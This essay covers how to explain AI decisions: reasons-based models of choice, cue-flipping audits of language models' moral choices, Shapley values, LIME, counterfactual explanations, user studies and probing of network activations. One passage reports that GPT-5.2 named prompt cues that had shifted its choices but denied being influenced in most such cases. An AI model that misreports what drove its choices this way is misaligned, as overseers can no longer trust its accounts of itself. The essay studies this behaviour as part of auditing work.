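A learned system's training data may contain the coincidence. Suppose nearly all the qualified applicants in a firm's past records applied through a professional body whose CV template has a blue banner. A shortlisting system trained on those records could learn to respond to the banner. Testing it on past cases held back from training would not expose the problem, because the banner accompanies the qualification in those cases too. To expose it, someone has to write the CVs that the records lack, some with the banner but no qualification and others with the qualification but no banner.

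*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) found a similar confusion within a single prompt. The researchers showed language models three worked examples of a choice between saving a group of men and saving a group of women. All three examples favoured the same sex, and the favoured group was always the smaller one. The researchers meant the examples to convey a preference for that sex, but in their reasoning the models sometimes inferred the rule "choose the option that saves fewer", which fits the examples equally well.

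### Criteria for choosing an explanation

When several reasons structures fit the same choices, Dietrich and List suggest three kinds of criteria for deciding between them. One is to count a property as salient only if it makes an observable difference to behaviour. If the coffee drinker still takes the coffee when it comes in a blue cup, this criterion excludes the cup's colour from the explanation.

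Another approach is to use data other than choices. For people, this means verbal reports or brain measurements, and the obvious counterparts for a neural network are its stated reasons and internal activity. Dietrich and List suggest that people may be more aware of which properties they are weighing than of which features of the situation led them to weigh those properties, since framing often works subconsciously.

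The remaining criterion is parsimony. The sets of salient properties should be small and change as little as possible, and the ranking should cover few bundles. These aims conflict in the shortlisting case. The ignoring explanation uses two properties at a time and ranks three bundles, but its salient properties change with the vacancy. The outweighing explanation keeps the same properties salient for every vacancy, but it needs four of them and ranks four bundles. Dietrich and List note that a large, unchanging set may be psychologically implausible, but this objection is weaker for a network that processes its whole input every time.

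### Predicting choices in new contexts

Different explanations of the same choices can also make different predictions, so Dietrich and List ask how far a reasons structure that fits the observed choices can be trusted to predict choices in new contexts. They define three predictors, which differ in how much they assume. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which each is accurate.

| Predictor | Which new contexts it covers | Accurate if |
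|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | Those that offer exactly the same bundles of admissible properties as an observed context | Some reasons structure explains all the chooser's choices, observed and unobserved |
| **Semi-courageous** | Those that share their context properties with an observed context, and whose options look the same to the chooser as those in some observed context | The reasons structure that fits the observed choices can be extended to explain the rest |
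| **Courageous** | As above, but only the context properties known to change what is salient have to match | The structure can be extended in this way, and no further context property changes what is salient |

Under the ignoring explanation, if two new people with the same listed properties as a and b apply for an ordinary vacancy, the cautious predictor predicts that the system will pick the one like a. If the applicants instead have {L, Q, N} and {L, N}, the cautious predictor makes no prediction, because nobody has seen the system choose between those bundles. The semi-courageous predictor predicts that the system will pick the qualified applicant, because the system ignores N for ordinary vacancies and so perceives {L, Q} and {L}, as it did with a and b. Under the outweighing explanation, the semi-courageous predictor can't make a prediction here, because the system would perceive {L,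 Q, N} and {L, N}, which are new. An explanation that treats fewer properties as salient therefore gives predictions for more cases, and has more chances to be wrong.

Suppose that every vacancy so far was for an office job, and a remote one comes up. If "remote" is on the list of context properties, the semi-courageous predictor again makes no prediction. The courageous predictor treats the remote job like an office job, because only urgency has been seen to change which considerations the system acts on. That is accurate only if remoteness doesn't change them too, which the observed choices cannot show. Dietrich and List make the same point about luxury goods. If none of the observed contexts offered any, we cannot know whether their presence would change what the chooser cares about.

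None of the three predictors covers the tie that the ignoring explanation predicts, because the system has never before perceived two candidates as identical. Dietrich and List mention a bolder extension that would require only that some available bundle rank at least as high as all the others.

Theorem 2 does not establish whether its conditions hold for a given chooser. How well we can tell depends on how large and representative the sample of observed contexts is. A small sample is easier to fit with some reasons structure, so a good fit to a few choices is weak evidence about the chooser's other choices.

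### When the system misreads the options

So far we have assumed that the system considers every option on offer. Kops and Tsakas (2026) drop this assumption in *Choice via AI*. In their model, an AI adviser first interprets the menu it is given, and may leave out some options and add others. It then recommends the option it ranks highest in that interpretation. For example, an adviser asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation might recommend one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly.

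They first assume only that enlarging the menu never removes anything from the adviser's interpretation. If the adviser picks y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one, it must rank x above y, because y was in its interpretation of the small menu and so was also in its interpretation of the larger one, from which it picked x. But choices may reveal only part of the ranking. In one of their examples with three options, the choices show that x ranks above y, but z could rank anywhere. An adviser's recommendations could therefore all suit a user whose preferences differ from its own.

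If the adviser always recommends something from the menu but may overlook any of the other options, its choices reveal nothing about its ranking, because each pick might be the only option it considered. Its choices reveal both its whole ranking and how it interprets each menu if its interpretation of one menu contains its interpretation of another exactly when the first menu contains the second. Without an assumption like this, when a shortlisting system passes over a strong candidate, its choices can't show whether it ranked her low or never read her file.

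### Pushing a model both ways

An experimenter can put the same case to a learned system many times, changing one detail at a time, which is much harder with a person who remembers the last question. Blandfort and colleagues did this with moral choices. In their main task, they asked a language model which of two groups it would prefer to save from death, such as three men or five women. The groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness, and each had one to ten members. The team tried every combination of sizes, in both orders, and repeated each comparison eight times.

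The team then added a cue favouring one group and, separately, the same cue favouring the other. There were seven kinds of cue, including a user's stated preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result, worked examples, and the claim that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour the group. All but the worked examples were a single sentence. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also adapted two existing benchmarks, BBQ, which tests for social bias, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral problems.

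They measured the effect of a cue as the change in the log-odds of choosing the group it favoured. Suppose a model saves the young 60% of the time without a cue and 80% of the time with a cue favouring them. The effect is ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.98. If the opposite cue raises the rate of saving the old only from 40% to 45%, its effect is about 0.20. The model is much easier to push towards the young than towards the old, which we could not have learned from its 60% starting rate.

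| | Saving lives | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in choice rate when a cue is added (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average drift when the test is simply repeated without a cue (percentage points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Conditions with no detectable initial preference in which the two opposite cues had significantly unequal effects | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that went against the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

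Correcting for the large number of tests lowers the figures in the third row to 43.0%, 28.6% and 3.4%. In one of the most extreme cases, a single sentence moved DeepSeek's choice rate on a set of BBQ questions about age from 47% to either 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence favoured. Grok without reasoning had no detectable preference between men and women. Telling it that it was male did not change this, but when told it was female, it saved the women 99% of the time.

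GPT-5.2 moved against the cue more often than any other model. Without a cue, it saved the young in 57% of cases. When the user said they preferred to save the young, the rate rose to between 79% and 94%, depending on the wording. When the user said they preferred to save the old, the rate also rose, to between 63% and 78%. This happened with all eleven wordings the team tried.

These shifts show that the cues affect the choices, but not how. "The user prefers this group" may itself be a consideration that the model weighs for or against saving the group. Or the cue may change what else the model treats as relevant, such as by drawing attention to age. The second possibility would explain why opposite cues can push a model in the same direction. One control experiment gives this possibility some support. The team replaced the survey result with a sentence saying that one group listened to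 more jazz. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, this irrelevant sentence had about four-fifths of the effect of the real survey cue. But an irrelevant version of the user's preference had little more than a third of the effect of the original, so merely mentioning a group can't explain the whole effect.

With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 tended to save poor people over rich people, even when the poor group was somewhat smaller. In another control, the team added a false sum to the prompt ("2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111"). The model's preference for the poor fell by about 11 percentage points, and the share of cases in which it saved the larger group rose from about 80% to 93%. This looks even more like a change in what counts, with group size seeming to gain influence at the expense of wealth. To represent it in a reasons structure, a modeller would have to list "the prompt contains a false sum" as a context property,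 which few would think to do.

### What the models said about the cues

Blandfort and colleagues also compared the choices with the models' written reasoning, which another language model classified. The cue usually had a larger effect when the model wrote that it would follow the cue, and the median effect was zero when the model wrote that it rejected it. Individual cases fit this pattern much less well, and some cues had strong effects even though the reasoning never mentioned them. Each comparison used only about eight responses with the cue and eight without, so some of this variation is due to chance.

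The models' reasoning was often informative about why they had saved the smaller group. When a cue was present, they usually cited it. When there was no cue, the most common rationale was the number of years the people had left to live, which appeared in 28% of the cases examined. But in 11%, the main rationale was saving more lives, although the model had chosen to save fewer. Nearly all of these cases came from DeepSeek, which seems to have confused the two options. When models moved against a cue, they typically mentioned fairness or discrimination in their reasoning. For example, one saved nine Nigerians rather than ten Americans to avoid a nationalistic bias.

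In a separate experiment, the team asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. They examined 5,200 choices from conditions in which the cue had significantly shifted the choice rate in the wrong direction. In 78% of these, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. All but 100 of the choices came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek admitted being influenced in 92% of its 100.

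The 78% of answers that denied any influence may not all have been false. A cue that raises the rate of saving the young from 57% to 70% may have changed only 13 choices in every 100, and a model that denies any influence on the other 87 could be right each time. The pattern of denials is more informative than their number. On BBQ, GPT-5.2 denied being influenced in only 21% of cases where the cue had worked as intended, but in 75% of cases where it had backfired. That fits Dietrich and List's suggestion that people may know what they weighed without knowing how the situation affected them.

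### Varying several properties at once

A factorial experiment varies several properties in every combination, so that the effect of one cannot be mistaken for the effect of another, as taste's effect could be mistaken for colour's. *Social Bias or Social Desirability* (2026) uses this design to compare people with language models, asking both to rate descriptions of invented people. The models rated every combination of the listed attributes, whereas people may rate only a sample of combinations large enough to estimate each attribute's effect.

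The shortlisting system has eight possible candidates to compare, depending on whether they have L, Q and N. They form 28 different pairs, and presenting each pair in both orders, for urgent and ordinary vacancies, gives 112 cases. The system can easily process them all, and the results would show whether a qualification ever makes a difference when the vacancy is urgent. But each further yes-or-no feature of the vacancy or the form doubles the number of cases. Ten more features would bring it to 114,688, so the modeller still has to decide which properties might matter.

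Changing a single quantity can also be informative, but the result is easy to misread. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) asks a model whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if it would then hit one other person, and then repeats the question with two other people. This is meant to test whether the model's guiding principle changes, for example from utilitarianism to deontology, when the harm from swerving passes some threshold. Suppose a model swerves in the first case but not in the second. It may have switched principles and begun to ignore the number of deaths, or it may have cared all along about both the number of deaths and the wrongness of steering into someone, with the second outweighing the first once two people would be hit. To distinguish these explanations, one could keep the two bystanders and increase the number of pedestrians. If the model starts to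 swerve again, the number of deaths still counted when it refused.

Other studies compare what a model endorses in general with what it does when values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values, with items such as the belief that everyone should have equal opportunities, and then put them in concrete situations where values conflicted. In those situations, the models tended to give lower relative priority to abstract values concerned with society as a whole, and higher relative priority to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand. One could use a reasons structure to describe this as a change in what the models treat as relevant. But the situations also put different things at stake from the questionnaire, so a model could have kept the same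 priorities while equality mattered less in the cases it was given.

### Do forced choices predict behaviour in use?

Most of these experiments make the model pick one of two answers. A common objection is that such choices are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, where it can ask a question, suggest a compromise or refuse. Blandfort and colleagues removed the "unknown" answer from BBQ to force a choice. They also discarded invalid responses, mostly refusals, which were rare overall but made up 51% of Llama's responses in one condition. Some models' reasoning also suggested that they were treating the question as a test, or as a harmless matter of taste. The researchers therefore describe their audit as probing choices under controlled pressure, not measuring the models' values.

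There is also evidence that a model's priorities depend on the response format. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models' priorities shifted when open-ended questions replaced multiple-choice ones. It also notes that the studies of value conflict it reviews all stop after a single response, whereas a conversation may go on for many turns. In Dietrich and List's terms, the response format is a context property. If it changes what a model treats as relevant, even the courageous predictor does not justify extending results from forced choices to open conversation.

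The objection is weaker where the system's real job is to choose from a fixed list. Blandfort and colleagues ran small pilots with more realistic tasks of this kind, using GPT-5.2 without reasoning. In one, the model chose which queue of visa applicants to process first, and it picked applicants affiliated with a Christian parish over those affiliated with an Islamic centre 89% of the time. That rate fell to 11% when the prompt said the office had typically given priority to the Christian group, and rose to 98% when it said the office had favoured the Muslim group. An auditor who tested only the version without precedents would have found a strong preference for the Christian group and missed that a sentence about the office's past practice could reverse it.

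A shortlisting system chooses from a list in ordinary use, so its owner can test it by sending edited CVs through the same intake as real ones and observing which candidates it chooses. To test a chatbot that advises a recruiter over a long conversation, the owner would have to vary the candidates' properties within such conversations, and someone would have to judge which candidate each piece of advice favoured.

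## What do feature weights and counterfactuals say about why a system decided?

The best-known explainable AI tools automate the kind of test an owner can run with edited CVs. They change the inputs of a single case and record how the output changes. Feature attribution methods then give each input a score for its contribution to the output, while other tools search for counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the inputs that would have altered the decision.

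A small example lets us compare feature weights and counterfactuals. Suppose a lender gives applicants 6 points for a steady income (A), 3 for a long credit history (B) and 3 for savings (C), and accepts everyone whose score reaches a pass mark. The score is 6A + 3B + 3C, where each letter is 1 if the applicant has the feature and 0 if not. An applicant with all three features scores 12, and the lender accepts her. Which of her features got her the loan?

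### Dividing up a score

One common answer uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a learned system, the method treats the features as the members and the system's score as the gain.

The calculation needs a baseline, which is the value each feature takes when it counts as absent. We start with every feature at its baseline, switch the features to the applicant's actual values one at a time, and note how much each switch changes the score. A feature's effect can depend on which features we have already switched, so we repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For feature i out of n features, the result is

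φ(i) = the sum, over all sets S that leave out i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when i is added to S.

With a baseline of zero, the order doesn't matter for the lender's applicant. Income always adds 6 points, and history and savings always add 3 each, so the Shapley values are 6, 3 and 3. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the actual score and the baseline score, which here is 12, and each value is the part of that difference its feature accounts for.

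The averaging matters when features interact. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a score equal to X + Y + 10XZ + 10YZ, for a case that has all three features. Z adds nothing if it comes first, 10 if it comes second and 20 if it comes last, for an average of 10. X and Y average 6 each. Three features have only six possible orders, but the number grows so fast that software for larger models has to sample them. The most popular package, SHAP, estimates Shapley values this way.

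### Fitting a line and drawing a map

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction by approximating the system near one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the system, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of the features. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The formula's weights are the explanation, and they estimate how the output varies with each feature among similar cases. The lender's score is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover 6, 3 and 3 as long as it kept all three features. A neural network's output usually isn't a weighted sum, so the formula is only an approximation, and it can change with the analyst's choice of which cases count as similar.

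Saliency maps are mostly used for images. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how sensitive the score for a label such as "malignant" is to a tiny change in that pixel, with the brightest areas showing where the score is most sensitive. This calculation needs a score that varies smoothly. A yes-or-no decision stays the same under almost every tiny change, so its sensitivity to nearly every pixel is zero. The map therefore describes the score behind a decision, but not the cut-off that turned the score into a decision.

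### Taking features away until the decision changes

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that meets two conditions. Setting all the features in the set to their baseline values changes the decision, and doing so for only some of them does not. In symbols, let C(I) = c be the decision about applicant I, and let I′(E) be the same applicant with the features in E set to baseline. Then E is an explanation if

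C(I′(E)) ≠ c, and C(I′(E′)) = c for every smaller set E′ contained in E.

Suppose the lender's pass mark is 5. The applicant would still pass with 6 points if she lost her steady income, or if she lost both her credit history and her savings. She would fail only if she lost her income and at least one of the other two. If the pass mark is 7, losing her income alone would be enough to fail her, and so would losing the other two together.

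| | Pass mark 5 | Pass mark 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Shapley values of the score (A, B, C)** | 6, 3, 3 | 6, 3, 3 |
| **Shapley values of the decision (A, B, C)** | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| **Smallest removals that reverse the acceptance** | {A, B} and {A, C} | {A} and {B, C} |

So her income made the difference on its own if the pass mark was 7, but not if it was 5. The Shapley values of the score are the same in both cases, because the pass mark isn't used to calculate the score.

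Dividing up the decision instead, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0, doesn't help here, as the table's middle row shows. With a pass mark of 5, A tips the decision unless it comes last, because by then B and C have already reached 6. With a pass mark of 7, A tips the decision unless it comes first. Either way, A tips the decision in four of the six orders, and B and C do so in one each.

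### Predictions and decisions

Fernández-Loría and colleagues conclude that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. A credit model may predict that someone has a 20% chance of defaulting. Whether to lend to her also depends on the interest rate, the size of the possible loss and the lender's cut-off, so a lender may accept a risky borrower who pays enough interest.

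Their interacting score shows how much the two can differ. If a system accepts every case that scores at least 1, Z has the largest Shapley value for the score but no influence on the decision. Z adds points only when X or Y is present, and either of those is already enough for acceptance. In another of their examples, removing a feature from the actual case reverses the decision, yet the feature's Shapley value is exactly zero, even when they calculate it for the decision itself. The feature tips the decision towards acceptance in some orders and towards rejection in others, and these effects cancel out.

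They found the same patterns in real data. For their first case study, they took 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, trained a model to predict defaults from 12 features, and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a predicted risk above 23%. Two refused applications, Loan 1 and Loan 4, had the same most important features according to SHAP. But Loan 1 had 6 counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had 15, and the two shared only one, that the loan was too large.

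They then restricted the explanation of Loan 4, a real application, to the two things the applicant could plausibly change, the loan amount and her income. Each got a weight of 0.5, and changing either would have secured the loan. When they made the lender's cut-off 2.5 percentage points stricter, she would have had to change both, but the weights were still 0.5 each, as in the pass-mark example.

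Their second case study used the Facebook pages that 587,745 Americans had Liked. An imaginary firm wanted to advertise to people over 50, so the researchers trained a model to predict age from 10,822 popular pages and targeted the 1% of users it rated most likely to be over 50. One of these users was 34. The researchers ran SHAP five times on this user. It gave a different list of the three most important pages in nearly every run, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all five lists. A counterfactual search took a tenth of a second, and its results included five pages, among them those of McCartney, Elvis Presley and Leonard Cohen. Removing the user's Like from any one of the five would have prevented the advert.

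This objection to feature weights is weaker than the one from the loans. The lists varied because SHAP relied on sampling, and eight times as many samples made them consistent for this user. More samples would not have made the weights for Loan 4 reflect the stricter cut-off.

In the third case study, a charity wanted to mail appeals to the households with the highest expected donations, which the researchers calculated by multiplying one model's probability of a gift by another model's estimate of its size. Each model had its own set of weights, and it was unclear how to combine them to explain why a particular household got a letter. The household's average past gift had a negative weight in the model of gift size, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to send the letter.

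Fernández-Loría and colleagues were promoting the counterfactual method, and they simulated the decisions in all three studies. But their central result doesn't depend on data, because anyone can check it using the three features of the lender's applicant. They also say their results don't discredit importance weights, which weren't designed to explain decisions.

### Inputs and considerations

A counterfactual explanation shows which inputs a decision depended on, but those inputs may not correspond to anything a person would call a consideration. For example, one explanation for Loan 1 is that the applicant's income and the lower end of her credit-score range were both too low. Another is that her income and the upper end of that range were both too low. A loan officer would see these as one explanation, since both ends describe the same credit score.

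The loan itself causes a similar problem. Every loan in the sample ran for three years at 13% interest, so the amount determines the monthly instalment, but the model took the two as separate inputs. The explanation that the loan was too large reduces the amount by $16,122 while leaving the instalment $540 above average. This explanation is true of the model, which would have accepted those numbers, but no loan on those terms could have them. Feature weights have a related defect, because they divide the influence of one consideration between two inputs.

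The gap is wider with images. A heat map that highlights a toad's back shows which part of the image the classifier was sensitive to, but not whether it responded to colour, texture or outline. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), a review of explanation systems, describes one by Akula and colleagues that finds the smallest change in meaningful features that would alter a classification. One such feature is bumpy skin, which a naturalist might also cite to tell a toad from a frog. But someone has to supply or approve the list of meaningful features, just as someone has to draw up the list of admissible properties in Dietrich and List's theory.

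### Postcodes and Paul McCartney

Inputs can also stand in for properties that the system never receives. We could truthfully tell the 34-year-old that Liking Paul McCartney's page led to the advert, but it would be more informative to say that the system treated them as probably over 50. Age was not an input, so it could not appear in an explanation based on feature weights or counterfactuals. We can include it only because we know that the researchers trained the model to predict age.

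It may be harder to tell why a postcode matters to a decision. Suppose a lender's model gives a large weight to postcode and refuses an applicant who would have got the loan at an address two streets away. The postcode might stand in for local house prices, which affect what the lender could recover if she defaulted. It might also stand in for the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood, or for a single branch that made bad loans there ten years ago. Whether she has grounds for complaint depends heavily on which of these it is, but the feature weight and the counterfactual are the same in every case.

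Comparing many postcodes can provide more evidence. If the model's treatment of them closely follows house prices, and ethnic make-up makes no further difference among areas with similar prices, the model is more likely to be using postcode as a proxy for house prices. This comparison requires data from outside the model and a guess about what the postcode might represent. The evidence will often remain ambiguous, because nobody can change a neighbourhood's house prices independently of its other characteristics.

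### Averages and context

Shapley values have particular difficulty with systems that use different criteria in different contexts. Suppose the shortlisting system that ignores qualifications for urgent vacancies gives a candidate one point for long experience, plus one for a formal qualification if the vacancy is ordinary, or one for being able to start immediately if it is urgent. A candidate who has long experience and a qualification but cannot start immediately applies for an urgent post, and gets one point for her experience.

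We calculate the Shapley values against a baseline of an ordinary vacancy and a candidate with none of these features. In half the orders, we switch on the qualification before the urgency, so the qualification adds a point, which the urgency then removes. In the other half, the vacancy is already urgent, so the qualification adds nothing. The qualification therefore gets a value of +½ and the urgency −½. The candidate would naturally conclude that her qualification helped her application a little, although the system ignored it.

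An analyst can avoid this by treating the vacancy as urgent in the baseline too, which makes the qualification's value zero. But she has to know in advance that urgency is part of the context and may affect which considerations count. In a system with hundreds of inputs, any of them might have this effect. A counterfactual test does better in this case without such knowledge, since removing the qualification leaves the score unchanged.

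### Why a feature counts

Suppose a hiring system rejected Nora mainly because she had left her last job quickly, and that this feature means what it appears to mean. She may still want to know why leaving early should count against her. Kasirzadeh divides the explanation of such a rejection into five parts: the training data, the learning process, the system's style of reasoning, how it represents Nora as a list of inputs, and the features the prediction depended on. Most explainable AI methods address only the reasoning or the features, but Nora's question is largely about the other three parts. Perhaps the firm trained the system on employees who left early because of a bad manager, or recorded how long people stayed but not why they left.

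Kasirzadeh compares this with insurance. An insurer sets someone's premium using a population's past claims, and mathematical results such as the law of large numbers explain why insurers can pool many people's risks. A customer who sees only that her age raised her premium learns none of this. Facts about training or statistics would explain why the system weights a feature as it does, but they wouldn't show whether it should.

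### Choosing among explanations

Loan 4 had 15 counterfactual explanations, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of features. Critics consider this a weakness of the method because people like simple explanations. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a decision can depend on its inputs in several ways, and that averaging these into one list of weights hides this. They are right, but someone still has to choose which explanation to show the applicant.

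Their search normally looks for the smallest sets first, but these are not always helpful. For a man warned that he is at high risk of a heart attack, the shortest explanation may be "you would not have got this warning if you were a woman", but he can do nothing with it. So they let the analyst assign a penalty to changing each feature. An infinite penalty for sex excludes it, and low penalties for daily habits favour explanations that mention diet or exercise. In the Facebook study, they gave obscure pages high penalties. For one user, this replaced an explanation citing two little-known pages with one citing four popular ones, including those of Pink Floyd and *American Idol*.

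The explanation also depends on the choice of baseline. For Loan 1, the researchers first compared the applicant with the average borrower, and she could have been told that her loan was too large. Then they compared each of her features with the value expected for an approved applicant who was otherwise like her. Her loan was now only $123 larger than expected, but her income was $32,568 lower, and low income became the only explanation. Neither the application nor the lender's rule had changed. The two baselines correspond to different foils in Miller's sense. An investor might want the comparison with the average loan, while the applicant would probably want to know why people like her were approved.

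A lender that chooses both the baseline and how much each change counts can abuse this freedom. It can avoid mentioning an embarrassing feature without telling the applicant anything false, as long as some other set of changes would also have reversed the decision.

### What the weights can establish

Defenders of feature weights can accept most of this and still have a good reply. Suppose the features are ones a loan officer would recognise, such as income and missed payments, and an analyst examines the weights and then changes only an applicant's income. If the decision changes, and the same happens for other applicants in other circumstances, it would be unreasonable to deny that income mattered.

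This reply seems right. It describes nearly the same test that Dietrich and List use to determine when choices reveal that a property is salient, with the weights suggesting which properties to test. The conditions are demanding, though, because the features must be meaningful, no two of them may be versions of the same thing, and the tests must cover the contexts of interest. When these conditions hold, the analyst learns that the system responds to income, but not whether it does so for the sake of something further, such as being repaid.

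In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) are more hostile to after-the-fact explanations. They argue that such an explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. If it is imperfect, the explanation misrepresents the original, or at least nobody knows whether it does.

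The argument has some force against LIME, whose fitted formula only imitates the system, but much less against counterfactual explanations. The statement "The system refused this application and would have accepted it with a smaller loan" can be completely true of a network that nobody understands, and anyone with access to the network can check it. An explanation can leave out most of how a system works without misrepresenting it. Afroogh and colleagues accept that developers can use LIME and SHAP to analyse and debug models, and object mainly to offering the results as justifications to the systems' users.

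### What people learn from them

An accurate explanation is of little use to someone who misreads it. For *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, Hoffman and colleagues selected 33 of 165 articles published from 2019 to 2021 and graded the 34 explanation systems described in them. Their seven-level scale ranks explanations by how well they help a user work out how an AI system behaves. Lists of features and saliency maps are at the bottom, followed by examples of successes, examples of failures, the system's decision rules, and diagnoses of why it failed. Level 6 explanations, which include counterfactuals, let the user explore what would change the output. At level 7, the user and the system adapt to each other. Many of the systems offered only low-level explanations.

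In the review, the researchers put interactive adaptation at the top of their scale because of psychological theory, before they graded any system, and they did not test users. The review therefore doesn't show that interactive adaptation contributes most to users' understanding, although Afroogh and colleagues cite it for that claim. Three of the researchers graded the systems. The first two agreed on only about half the systems at first, and the team revised the definitions of the levels as it went along. The review is evidence about what developers were offering a few years ago, but it doesn't establish which explanations work.

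Two experiments from 2026 tested users. For *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict an AI system's output for wines, forest plots or people's incomes, with five attributes given for each case. Some people saw no explanation, some saw importance scores, which showed how strongly attributes supported the output, and some saw signed scores, which also showed whether each attribute counted for or against it. SHAP or LIME produced the scores. With the explanations on screen, people with signed scores did significantly better than people with none, and marginally better than people with importance scores. After the scores were removed, people who had trained with either kind also did better than people who had trained without scores, although the details varied with the dataset.

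The researchers had earlier asked 20 students to think aloud during the same task. All the students who saw signed scores used roughly the same method, adding up the bars on each side and choosing the larger total. This is a sensible way to predict the output because Shapley values sum to the output by design, but someone could do it with the names of the attributes covered up. People's better performance after the scores were removed is stronger evidence that they had learned something about the system.

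Importance scores led to more confusion. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted models of different ways of reasoning to each person's answers, and estimated that people ignored the scores in 22–35% of sessions. In another 3–7%, people seemed to treat the scores as the attributes themselves, looking for patterns such as "if acidity is more important than alcohol, the answer is type 1". The researchers inferred these figures from the answers and did not ask participants how they had reasoned.

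The other experiment, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), compared a decision tree with a list of weights. Earlier comparisons had given conflicting results. In this one, 340 people saw one format or a mixture of both as explanations of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms by six attributes. They first predicted the network's output in 40 trials, and in 40 more they tried to change the output by altering one attribute. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

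| | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the output for mushrooms, explanation visible** | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| **Predicting the output for wines, explanation hidden** | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| **Changing the output for wines** | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither format was better overall. The tree suited the mushrooms, whose attributes affected the output less evenly, and the weights suited the wines. People found the tree hard to remember and the weights easier. Both experiments excluded volunteers who failed a simple comprehension check, 165 in the first and 300 in the second, so the results probably make the explanations look better than they are.

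Changing the output is the task most like what a refused applicant faces, and people were worse at it than at predicting the output. Even when given weights, they succeeded less than half the time with the wines. This fits Fernández-Loría and colleagues' claim that people can't tell from weights what would change a decision, but the experiment didn't include counterfactual explanations, so we don't know from it whether those would have worked better. Some people repeated an earlier change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated that those who had learned the tree did this in about 43% of trials.

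The explanations were also partly to blame. Both the tree and the weights came from simpler models that imitated the network, and they matched its output in only 90% of the cases used. In simulations of the task, the simulated user succeeded more often when it moved an attribute well past the point where the explanation implied the output would change. The researchers inferred that the network's boundaries often differed from those in the explanations. A participant could therefore read the tree correctly, move the alcohol content just past its threshold, and still get the same answer from the network.

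## Can the considerations be found inside the network?

Researchers can study a network directly, by reading the numbers inside it while it processes a case, instead of relying on a simpler imitation like the decision tree for the wines.

Each layer of a network turns a case into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. A list of 4,000 activations is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Much of the research relies on the finding that a human concept often corresponds to a direction in this space, so that cases with the concept lie further along the direction than cases without it.

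Suppose an analyst finds a direction for "has a formal qualification" in the shortlisting system. She might conclude that the network *represents* the qualification, meaning that its activations differ depending on whether the candidate has one; that it *uses* the qualification, meaning that adding or removing this difference changes whom it picks; or that it *treats the qualification as counting for* a candidate. An explanation by reasons needs the third claim, and evidence for the first two is not enough to establish it.

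### Reading a property from the activations

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the network's activations. The analyst records the activations for many candidates, some qualified and some not, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new candidates, the activations contain information about the qualification.

But a probe finds only what someone trained it to find. An analyst who never thinks of the blue banner on the professional body's CV template will not train a probe for it. A probe can also succeed when the property plays no part in the decision, because probes may recover information that a model encodes but does not use (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

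Sparse autoencoders, which became prominent in 2023 and 2024, don't require anyone to choose the concepts beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features. It is trained to rebuild the original network's activations accurately from only a few features at a time. A person or a language model then names a feature by examining the inputs that activate it most strongly.

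People still label the features, but after training instead of before it. They might mislabel one, for example by calling it "qualification" when it responds to letters after a person's name. The features also depend on how large a dictionary the analyst chooses and how strongly they penalise the use of many features. One setting might produce a single feature for qualifications, and another might produce separate features for degrees, diplomas and licences.

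### Testing whether a concept affects the output

In 2017, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, went beyond probing by asking how sensitive a network's output was to a concept. Their test of whether stripes matter to an image classifier's recognition of zebras works as follows:

1. Collect some photographs of striped things and some random photographs.
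2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The *concept activation vector*, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the striped ones and scaled to length 1.
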